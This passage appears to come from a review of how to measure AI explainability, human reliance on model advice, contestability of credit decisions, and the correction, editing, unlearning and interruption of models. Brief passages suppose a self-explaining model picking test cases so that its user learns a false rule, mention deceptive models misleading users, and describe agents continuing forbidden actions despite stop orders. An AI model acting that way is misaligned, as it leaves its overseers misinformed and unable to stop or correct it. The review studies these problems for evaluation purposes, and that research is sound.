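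The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion the volunteers could apply to the new question. Other explanations contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer, and some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of it.

People who can predict a model's outputs may still miss its mistakes, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In one experiment, about 600 people estimated apartment prices with help from either a simple model whose workings were visible or a black box. Those with the simple model predicted its outputs better, but they were no better at detecting its sizeable mistakes. For one unusual apartment, their own price estimates were worse than the black-box group's (p = 0.008).

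### Deciding when to take advice

To study reliance, the tester gives participants a question and the model's answer, then records whether they adopt it. The tester knows which answers are right and calculates two error rates:

wrongly accepting = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

wrongly rejecting = right answers rejected / all right answers

Appropriate reliance means keeping both low. Someone who accepts everything never wrongly rejects an answer but wrongly accepts 100% of the bad ones.

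In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 American adults and published their analysis plan in advance. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions using responses from a fictional assistant, Theta, that was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Wrongly accepting | Wrongly rejecting |
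|---|---|---|
| nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations led participants to accept more right answers (p = 0.002) but also more wrong ones, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. If participants' error rates on right answers and on wrong answers had stayed the same, the gain would have been about 9 points with Theta right nine times in ten, and accuracy would have fallen slightly with Theta right one time in five. Accuracy can therefore rise because people agree more often with a model that is usually right, even if their judgement hasn't improved.

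Sources reduced both errors, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. The effect of sources on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). Participants often accepted wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. With no explanation or sources, participants accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

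The best evidence that explanations can help comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people, 20 in each of four groups, ten logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers selected questions so that it was right on 60% of them. Because the questions had several options, participants could reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. The researchers therefore measured recovery, the share of wrong answers that participants replaced with the right one:

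accuracy = 0.6 × share of right answers accepted + 0.4 × recovery

Participants who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 48.5%. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and accuracy rose to 72.5% (p < 0.001). This was higher than ChatGPT-5's own accuracy of 60%, although participants still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The groups were small, and the reported test statistics for accuracy and recovery are identical, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The p-value comes from a separate comparison between groups.

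Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where participants had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. In an experiment with 100 people, those working alone got 24.6% right and those with some form of AI support got 53.5 to 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heat map or the model's probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task, which is plausible because people can check a verbal argument against the wording of a question. But the language-model explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their quality may also have mattered. On the LSAT questions, explanations by human experts brought accuracy to only 55.5%, so putting the argument into words was not enough to ensure high accuracy.

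### Finding the model's mistakes

In an error-finding test, participants judge whether the model's answer is correct. Testers use problems that participants can follow but can't solve, because someone who can solve a problem doesn't need the explanation. A simple score is

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Someone who accepts every answer, or tosses a coin, scores about zero.

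For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 high school graduates into five groups of 25. Each participant judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
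|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer improves their judgement, but the figures don't support this contrast. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they discriminated between the two as well as people who saw both sides. The group that saw both sides did accept the lowest share of wrong answers, which matters most where accepting a mistake does serious harm. But each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, and even the largest gain in discrimination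 is only about one and a half standard errors.

People may do better with the underlying evidence than with an explanation of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those given a tool that retrieved relevant passages did about as well as those given only the full document, and worked faster. Participants who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on the explanation too much and were less accurate.

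### Satisfaction and accuracy

Asking people whether an explanation helped is easier than measuring what they can do with it, but the two methods often give different results. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well a system called Theta justified its answers. When Theta gave explanations without sources, the average rating was nearly the same for right answers (5.52) as for wrong ones (5.51).

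Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes to 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them after R1 had answered. They said yes to only 56.5% of R1's full reasoning texts. When participants found R1's reasoning helpful, they correctly judged whether its answer was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they didn't.

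A smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer. On visual puzzles, 27 people answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then its explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but increased after the explanation (p = 0.010). On the LSAT questions, by contrast, the explanations with the highest ratings also led to the highest accuracy. Ratings can therefore match how much explanations help, but a tester who collects only ratings can't tell when they do.

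### Models that teach their users

The explanations in these experiments are fixed texts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2025) proposes that models teach people how the models work through conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer clarifications without waiting for a question. Kim and colleagues hope that people could learn concepts that only the model has so far, such as new ideas in chess.

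They suggest testing whether the user has learned a concept, such as what the model counts as a good answer, by asking her to predict how the model will judge new examples. If nobody can observe the model's judgement directly, the tester would measure a practical result, such as a chess player's rating. Where the aim is to improve the model, the test is whether the user can get it to behave better. This is weaker evidence of understanding, because people can also improve a model by trial and error.

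When an explanation is given in conversation, the user's replies shape it, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment or isolate the cause of a result. Been Kim and colleagues call this the "human-entangled-in-the-loop" problem. Reliance is also harder to score in a conversation because a response can be partly correct, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. One workable method is to plant plausible misinformation in a model's responses and measure how far it influences the user's final work, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) did with 77 participants.

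Another difficulty is that the system being tested is also the teacher. Suppose the loan model could talk, and taught the applicant that it refuses people with high debt. If it also chose the test cases, it could leave out people it refuses only for low income, and she would get full marks for learning a wrong rule. The tester therefore has to choose the cases, and should collect the model's decisions in a separate session, since a model that has just described a rule may follow it for the rest of the conversation.

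A cooperative model can also teach something false, because models have little insight into why they behave as they do. Been Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead its user and that inspecting a model's internals directly may be better for high-stakes uses. They also propose questioning a model while altering its internal parts, to see whether its account fits the observed effects, but they report no experiment. A useful control group would learn from a second model that had seen only the first one's outputs. If that group made equally good predictions, the comparison would provide no evidence that the first model's self-knowledge had helped.

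### Simulated users

Been Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for users while researchers develop a teaching method, because experiments with people are expensive. Hong and Roth compared such stand-ins with their volunteers. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations and the averages cover three models. However, a stand-in's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

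A language model standing in for a person may not need an explanation to predict a classifier's outputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. On several datasets, the language models were right more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the category names. They could do the classification themselves, and they shared many of the classifier's mistakes. An explanation that associated "dentist" with dentistry and teeth got the same average score as one that listed scholarship and professors as evidence against "dentist".

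Hiding the category names created another shortcut. An explanation that only revealed which profession "Class 0" stood for did better than every real explanation method, though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a check, using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that the stand-ins can't easily solve. They tested only fairly small models that didn't write out their reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

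With these precautions, simulated users can help researchers discard poor explanations before recruiting anyone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, used a language model's predictions to show that fluent explanations were not necessarily the most useful. But researchers still need to test explanations on people to find out whether a busy clerk would read one, check its sources or become more confident without becoming more accurate.

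## Measuring whether a decision can be challenged

An applicant who understands exactly why a model rejected her loan application still has to get the lender to reconsider. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) points out that the usual requirements for explainable systems don't oblige anyone to correct a fault that an explanation exposes. A test of contestability therefore has to cover the whole process of challenging a decision, including the parts that involve only staff and paperwork.

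### Five steps

To challenge a decision, a person has to learn that a model made it, get the reasons, find grounds to dispute them, reach someone with the power to reverse the decision, and get a reasoned answer. Testers could measure each step separately.

| Step | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Learning that a model decided | share of refused applicants who know this when asked |
| Getting the reasons | share who receive them, and the delay |
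| Finding a ground of dispute | share who spot an error that testers planted in their file |
| Reaching someone with power to reverse | share of challenges that reach such a person, and the time to review |
| Getting a reasoned answer | share of replies that address the applicant's ground |

Independent readers would have to judge the replies, and they would fail one that said only "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands." The measure of review time should include cases that are still open, because otherwise a lender that never finishes its difficult reviews would appear faster than it is.

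Losses compound from step to step. If 80% of the wrongly refused applicants who reach each step get through it, only 33% get through all five (0.8⁵). Making any single step perfect raises that to 41%, so a better explanation can't do much for people whose appeals then stall.

### Why the reversal rate misleads

The share of appeals that succeed is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 100 people, and every reversal corrects a real mistake.

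| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 10 | 200 |
| Reversals | 8 | 70 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 35% |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 92 | 30 |

Lender A has the higher rate because hardly anyone appeals without an overwhelming case. Its rate could rise further if its model made more blatant mistakes. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from good decisions or from reviewers who never overrule the model.

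A better measure is the share of all wrong decisions that the lender reverses, including those nobody appealed. Testers also need the share of correct decisions that it upholds, because a lender that granted every appeal would score perfectly on the first measure if everyone who received a wrong decision appealed. Auditors could estimate both by re-examining a random sample of decisions, appealed or not.

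Measuring whether a decision can be challenged would first require settling what counts as a wrong decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two standards. Refusing a loan is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid it. It is epistemically incorrect if her true circumstances, as far as the chosen features capture them, don't justify a refusal at the level of risk the lender accepts.

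The two standards can give very different counts. Suppose a lender approves only people whose chance of repaying is above 90%, and it refuses 100 people who each have an 80% chance. About 80 of them would have repaid, so about 80 refusals are normatively incorrect, but none is epistemically incorrect. Auditors usually can't tell which applicants would have repaid, because none of them got the loan. They can count errors in the lender's records much more easily.

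### Grounds that justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by a lender's own principles, should persuade it to reverse a decision. One is an incorrect feature value that changes the outcome. If the lender has put somebody else's debt on an applicant's file and she has no other problem, correcting the file gets her the loan. But if her income is also so low that the loan model would refuse her without the debt, proving the error gives her no case for a reversal.

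Another is predictive multiplicity, where models that are equally well supported by the evidence make conflicting predictions about the same person. Suppose the lender's old model refuses someone whose only problem is high debt, while its new one approves her. If the evidence supported both models equally, she could argue that she was refused because of an arbitrary choice of model. A lender could measure this by training several equally accurate models and reporting how many would approve her. It would need to decide beforehand how much disagreement justifies reversing a refusal. In a large enough collection, at least one model will probably approve almost any borderline applicant, so reversing the decision every time would effectively lower the standard for approval.

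The third kind, neglected overruling evidence, concerns facts the model leaves out. An applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which a model with three inputs can't take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues rank this as the strongest ground because it bears on whether she would actually repay.

They argue that standard explanation methods give weaker grounds. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. This contradicts common sense, so the model is probably wrong about some applicant like her, but it may still be right about her. Similarly, if a nearly identical applicant got a loan, the lender's mistake may have been approving him. Such a conflict is a good reason to open a review, which is all Huang and Grote require at that stage, but it doesn't settle what the review should conclude.

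Freiesleben and colleagues take the lender's principles as given and deliberately leave aside disputes about the rules themselves, such as an applicant's objection that no lender should consider her postcode. Their levels of evidence are therefore a useful scale for claims that a lender misapplied its own standard, but auditors would need something else for complaints that the standard is unfair.

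### The cheapest change that flips the decision

When the applicant accepts the decision and wants a different one next time, she needs recourse. The usual tool is a counterfactual explanation, in the form of the cheapest change to her application that would flip the outcome. If *x* is her application, *x*′ a changed one and *s* the refusal score, then

counterfactual = the *x*′ that minimises cost(*x*, *x*′), subject to *s*(*x*′) < 0.5

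Suppose it would take the applicant 1 month to move to another postcode, 6 months to get a better-paid job and 10 months to pay off her debt, and that she can only do one thing at a time. Time is then a reasonable measure of how hard each change is for her.

| Change | Time | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 month | refusal | refusal |
| Income | 6 months | refusal | approval |
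| Debt | 10 months | refusal | approval |
| Income and debt | 16 months | approval | approval |

A counterfactual is valid if the change flips the decision, and testers can report the share that are valid. Under the old model, a notice that names only income fails this test. The applicant spends six months raising her income, applies again and gets the same score of 0.9, because her debt alone is enough for a refusal. The notice would have worked for someone whose only problem was income, so average validity could be high even though the notice fails everyone with two problems.

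Closeness is how small the change is compared with the alternatives. Moving house is the quickest change in the table but isn't valid, so the closest valid counterfactual takes 16 months under the old model and 6 under the new one. The result depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. If the tester counted changed features, raising income and paying off debt would tie under the new model, although one takes four months longer.

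A suggested change is feasible if the applicant can make it. A search that doesn't account for her circumstances may suggest becoming younger, or doubling her income while working fewer hours. Testers can rule out impossible changes in advance, but they would have to follow up real applicants to find out how many manage to make the others. A challenge to a past decision doesn't require a feasible change, since evidence of racial discrimination is a ground for review even though nobody can change their race.

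A counterfactual also has to remain valid after retraining, because the lender may have a different model by the time the applicant is ready to reapply. Suppose the lender is using the new model and tells her to raise her income. If it goes back to the old model five months later, she will raise her income and still be refused. Advice to change both income and debt would have worked under either model, but following it would have taken her ten more months. The easiest change is generally fragile in this way because it takes the applicant only just past the approval threshold. Testers can retrain the model on newer data and count how many recommended changes still work. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant without requiring her to make both changes.

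Freiesleben and colleagues argue that recourse should change both the decision and the underlying fact, so that the lender approves the applicant's loan and she repays it. If a change affects only the model's prediction, the lender will eventually see the defaults and have good reason to retrain the model so that the change no longer works.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American law has required lenders to explain credit refusals. A lender must give its "principal reasons" or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists examples from the official sample form, such as insufficient income, length of employment and no credit file. The lender must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one, but neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly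 defines what makes a reason principal.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation suggests two ways to choose which factors to name. The lender can name those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains.

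Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for complex models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent. The method groups related inputs into factors that a notice can list, then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares.

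Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which such a notice leaves out the most useful information. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score means a higher risk. Late payments add 3 to it and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) add 4, but only when they occur together.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if corrected alone |
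|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the applicant needs her score to fall by 3.5, correcting utilisation alone would be enough, but the notice doesn't list it. If she needs it to fall by 6, she could correct both listed factors and still be refused, because together they would lower it by only 5.5. And if the utilisation figure is a clerical error, she has no reason to check it.

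Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but fail on the loan model, where correcting income or debt alone changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge a similar case but don't offer a replacement rule. A notice could instead name the smallest set of factors whose correction would bring approval. The loan applicant's notice would name income and debt, and the notice for someone who needs a fall of 3.5 would name either utilisation or credit history. But the second notice would omit late payments, which have the largest Shapley share and may well be a principal reason in law. Two separate statements, one giving the reasons for the refusal and one listing the changes that would lead to approval, would serve the applicant better than a single list.

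Grouping the inputs also makes errors harder to find. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses a related method with six groups of inputs, and cautions that a large share for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant who learns only the name of the group doesn't know which entry to dispute. The shares add up exactly to the difference in scores, but the paper notes that this doesn't show the lender chose a suitable reference profile.

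### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If the decision rests on a contract or on consent, they can also demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

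In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The referring court saw clear signs that this account didn't match the assessment behind the refusal.

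An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the data used, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert thought the company should also supply a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice instead ruled that she has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, mainly so that she can contest the decision. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard.

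The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but a lender could follow the suggestion and still mislead people. Under the old loan model, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that neither a higher income alone nor a lower debt alone would have made a difference. She might wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so the explanation has to include changes made together.

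A short explanation is also hard for her to verify. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see and can compare the explanation with the real procedure. The ruling rejects a national law that excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule. Checking an explanation this way may still take a long time. An Austrian court first found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the woman was still waiting for a proper explanation when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

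Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, where a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Its wording doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose lender has a clerk make the final decision using the model's score. It doesn't by itself give her a right to have the decision reviewed.

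It is unclear when people can start relying on Article 86. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying them among those postponed to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt includes creditworthiness assessment among the affected uses. A loan applicant could argue that Annex III already lists her lender's system, and the lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until a court or regulator settles the point, she can safely count on the right only from December 2027.

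The duty in Article 26(11) of the AI Act to tell people that a high-risk system is involved also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. An applicant might therefore have a right to an explanation before the Act requires anyone to tell her that such a system was involved. The GDPR partly fills this gap, since it already requires companies to disclose solely automated decisions.

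### Scales for contestability

The simplest way to assess contestability is a checklist. The *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) has questions about whether people can contest an AI decision, what process exists for reviewing it and how transparent that process is. A checklist can reveal that a lender has no appeals procedure. But Lender A, which left 92 of its 100 wrong refusals in place, could give answers as good as Lender B's.

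Moreira and colleagues proposed a broader formal treatment in 2025. Freiesleben and colleagues describe it as covering risk analysis, accountability and the reversal of decisions, but chose to study only reversal. The broader definition suits a regulator who wants to inspect a whole organisation, and it includes work that an individual applicant would never see. However, combining such different things into one number can be misleading. A lender that scored 90 out of 100 for risk analysis, 90 for accountability and 0 for reversal would still average 60, even though nobody could get a decision changed.

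Multiplying the scores would give that lender a zero, which makes more sense because applicants have to complete the steps in sequence. But the product would still hide where they get stuck. A regulator would learn more from the five separate results, with a minimum for each, and from the share of known mistakes that the lender corrects. Planting errors in test applications would make it possible to measure that share without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

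## Measuring whether a model can be corrected or stopped

A successful appeal changes one decision, but the lender's model will repeat the mistake with the next applicant unless somebody changes the model too. A lender that discovers a fault may also need to stop the model before anyone can repair it. A clerk might be able to overrule any refusal but not fix the model, and engineers who can retrain it overnight might be unable to stop it halfway through a task.

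### Correcting one decision

The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, and the second part computes the decision from those concepts. A person who spots a wrong prediction can overwrite it, and the second part then recalculates the decision. Suppose the lender's model reads bank statements, predicts "low income" and "high debt", and feeds both into the loan formula. If it mistakes a savings account for a debt, a clerk can change "high debt" to "no".

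Testers correct more and more of the model's concept predictions and plot its accuracy against the number corrected. They usually simulate the person making corrections by copying the right values from the dataset. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), correcting two of ten concepts on knee X-rays cut the typical error in a severity score from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The curve depends on which concepts the clerk checks first. Suppose 100 applicants have neither low income nor high debt. The model gets both concepts right for 70 of them, one wrong for 20 and both wrong for 10. Checking one concept per file at random raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, while always choosing a wrong concept if the file has one raises it to 90%. Either way, accuracy reaches 100% after two checks per file. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that correcting concepts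 individually generally worked better than correcting them in groups, except when the choice was random.

A model's accuracy before correction is a poor guide to how much corrections will help. The 2020 paper found that models with similar accuracy on the task and the concepts could respond quite differently to corrections. One reason is leakage, where the concept values carry extra information. For example, the network might output 0.93 for high debt in one neighbourhood and 0.97 in another, and the second part could learn to infer the postcode from the decimals. A clerk who replaces 0.93 with 1 would then also change the postcode signal. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that because of leakage, correcting several concepts can even increase the error.

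Restricting concepts to the values 0 and 1 reduces leakage, but models restricted this way in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) started far less accurate and improved slowly over the first few corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which penalises surplus information, became more accurate with each group of concepts corrected.

The simulation can also cause a dip in the curve. Some testers overwrite a concept with a very high or very low value taken from the training data. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this can make predictions worse even if the model already had the concept right.

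### Editing a model's behaviour

Model editing makes a model give a new answer to a chosen question without retraining it from scratch. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) gives the three usual measures:

reliability = share of edited questions that get the new answer

generalisation = share of rephrased questions that get the new answer

locality = share of unrelated questions whose answer stays the same

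*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) combines the three scores into a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 100%, 20% and 95% have an ordinary average of 72% but a harmonic mean of 43%. On one common dataset, CounterFact, an edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, so a model could pass with a 2% probability for the new answer and 1% for the old one, yet still output something else.

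Suppose the lender decides that high debt alone should no longer lead to a refusal. In the loan network, the score is 0.1 + 0.8A − 0.8B, where A = *r*(*i* + *d*) and B = *r*(*i* + *d* − 1). An engineer who believes that A counts the applicant's problems deletes the connection from debt to A. A second engineer notices that debt also feeds into B and deletes both connections. They test their edits on 1,000 applicants.

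| Applicants | Number | Decision wanted | Correct after editing A | Correct after editing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high debt only | 100 | approval | 100 | 100 |
| low income only | 150 | refusal | 150 | 150 |
| both | 50 | refusal | 0 | 50 |
| neither | 700 | approval | 700 | 700 |

Both edits have a reliability of 100%. The first has a locality of 850/900, or 94%, but it gives the wrong decision for every applicant with both problems. Edits are most likely to cause errors in cases close to the target, so testers should report those cases separately. This network receives fixed inputs, so testers can't rephrase them. If a language model made the decisions, testers could send it 100 letters that describe a large debt in other words. If it approved 70, generalisation would be 70%.

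An edit can also work through a shortcut that ignores the meaning of the sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), researchers edited a model with either "X is Y" or "X is not Y", then gave it "X is" or "X is not" to complete. The model tended to answer "Y" whichever edit and prompt they used.

### Success rates and side effects

Published success rates for editing used to be nearly perfect. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this to the tests. Testers usually fed the model the correct answer word by word as it generated its own, then cut its output to the length of the correct answer. Suppose an edit teaches the model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Even if the model gets the first name wrong, the test still gives it "Horacio" before it predicts the next word, and cuts anything false it adds after "Coppola".

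Six editing methods scored about 96% in such tests. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer on its own, the methods averaged 38.5%. One method, GRACE, fell from 98% to 1%, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then added false information. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10%.

Those models are old, but long series of edits still damage newer ones. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two rival methods brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on three general language tasks close to zero after 100 edits, while the paper's own method kept them near their original level for 500. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits, using a method that changes only selected entries in a memory for short word sequences. In both cases, the best result comes from the people who designed the method.

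The usual three measures can miss even severe damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and method with their published settings. After 1,000 edits, three of the five had fallen to chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality scores showed no sign of damage.

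Anand also found a subtler change in a model whose MMLU score was the same to four decimal places. He gave it documents that contradicted what it remembered, and calculated

preference = log(probability of the remembered answer / probability of the document's answer)

Some of a model's answers should be harder to change than others, so this number should vary from fact to fact. After 1,000 edits, its spread across unedited facts fell by 36%. Anand interprets this as the model losing its ability to judge evidence. But the smaller spread alone doesn't show that the model relied on the wrong documents more often, because the spread isn't an error rate.

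An edit also has to survive later training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that further training on other data often weakens edits. The effect is generally larger in smaller models and when the training changes all the weights. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts are lost more easily than facts from the original training, probably because an edit sits in a few layers and relies on a single phrasing. It recommends not changing the edited layer in later training. But the first paper found that training only the other layers can still remove edits, so developers should repeat editing tests after every update.

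### Removing what a model has learned

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The basic test is whether the model stops answering questions about the removed material but still answers other questions. Two extra tests measure how much of the targeted knowledge or behaviour remains.

*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested how making language models unlearn a single example affects their answers about similar ones. In most cases, the answers were less accurate than before the unlearning but still more accurate than if the models had never seen the examples.

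The other test is to train the model further on harmless data and check whether the removed material comes back. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for this, uses training data that doesn't contain the answers but varies in how closely it relates to them. All of it partly reversed the unlearning, and the most closely related data did so most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure rather than similar subject matter, and cites earlier work in which training on chemistry brought back knowledge of business. A routine update by a developer could therefore undo a safety measure. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers a possible explanation, finding that unlearning barely changed the first two thirds of a model's layers and mostly altered the last ones. This suggests that the model kept the knowledge and only stopped expressing it.

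*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that the extra training may put the information back. Giving the same training to a comparison model that never learned the material can help testers estimate this effect. Suppose a model scores 80% on the removed material before unlearning, 25% afterwards and 58% after further training. It has recovered 33 of the 55 points it lost. If the same training takes the comparison model from 25% to 36%, then about 11 of those 33 points are probably new learning, and the other 22 are evidence that the unlearning was incomplete. The paper also found that results depend on whether the data is multiple-choice questions or whole documents, so testers should try both.

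### Whether understanding helps

In the loan network, the engineer who knew that debt feeds into both A and B made the better edit. The evidence that understanding a network helps people edit it is much weaker for large networks. When Basu and colleagues tried to repair missed medical hazards in one model, adjusting the relevant concepts did no better than adjusting random ones. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that editing a single component changed a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model, although the behaviour was clearly not located in that component. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the editor understood the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists reliable editing and unlearning among the things that a better understanding of networks might one day make possible.

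People can evidently change a model without understanding it, but they are then less able to predict what else will change. For this reason, *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) argues that developers who give users more influence over a model should also improve their understanding of it. The first engineer had complete control over the weights but a theory that was only half right. Someone who knew about B would have thought to test applicants with both problems. For now, partial understanding may be most useful for deciding which side effects to test for.

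### Overriding a running system

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) call such a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and restrict it while it runs, and if it stays as useful as usual without them. They list five properties. Authority means that higher-ranking orders prevail over the task. Interruptibility means that the system halts in time and doesn't continue by another route. Runtime enforceability means that forbidden actions can be blocked during use, rather than just discouraged by training. Persistence means that an order stays in force over many steps, and auditability means that people can later inspect what happened.

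Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 tasks in six risk categories. Each task combines a goal, a restriction or stop condition, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging the result. The score is

failure rate = tasks where the agent materially advances the forbidden behaviour / all tasks

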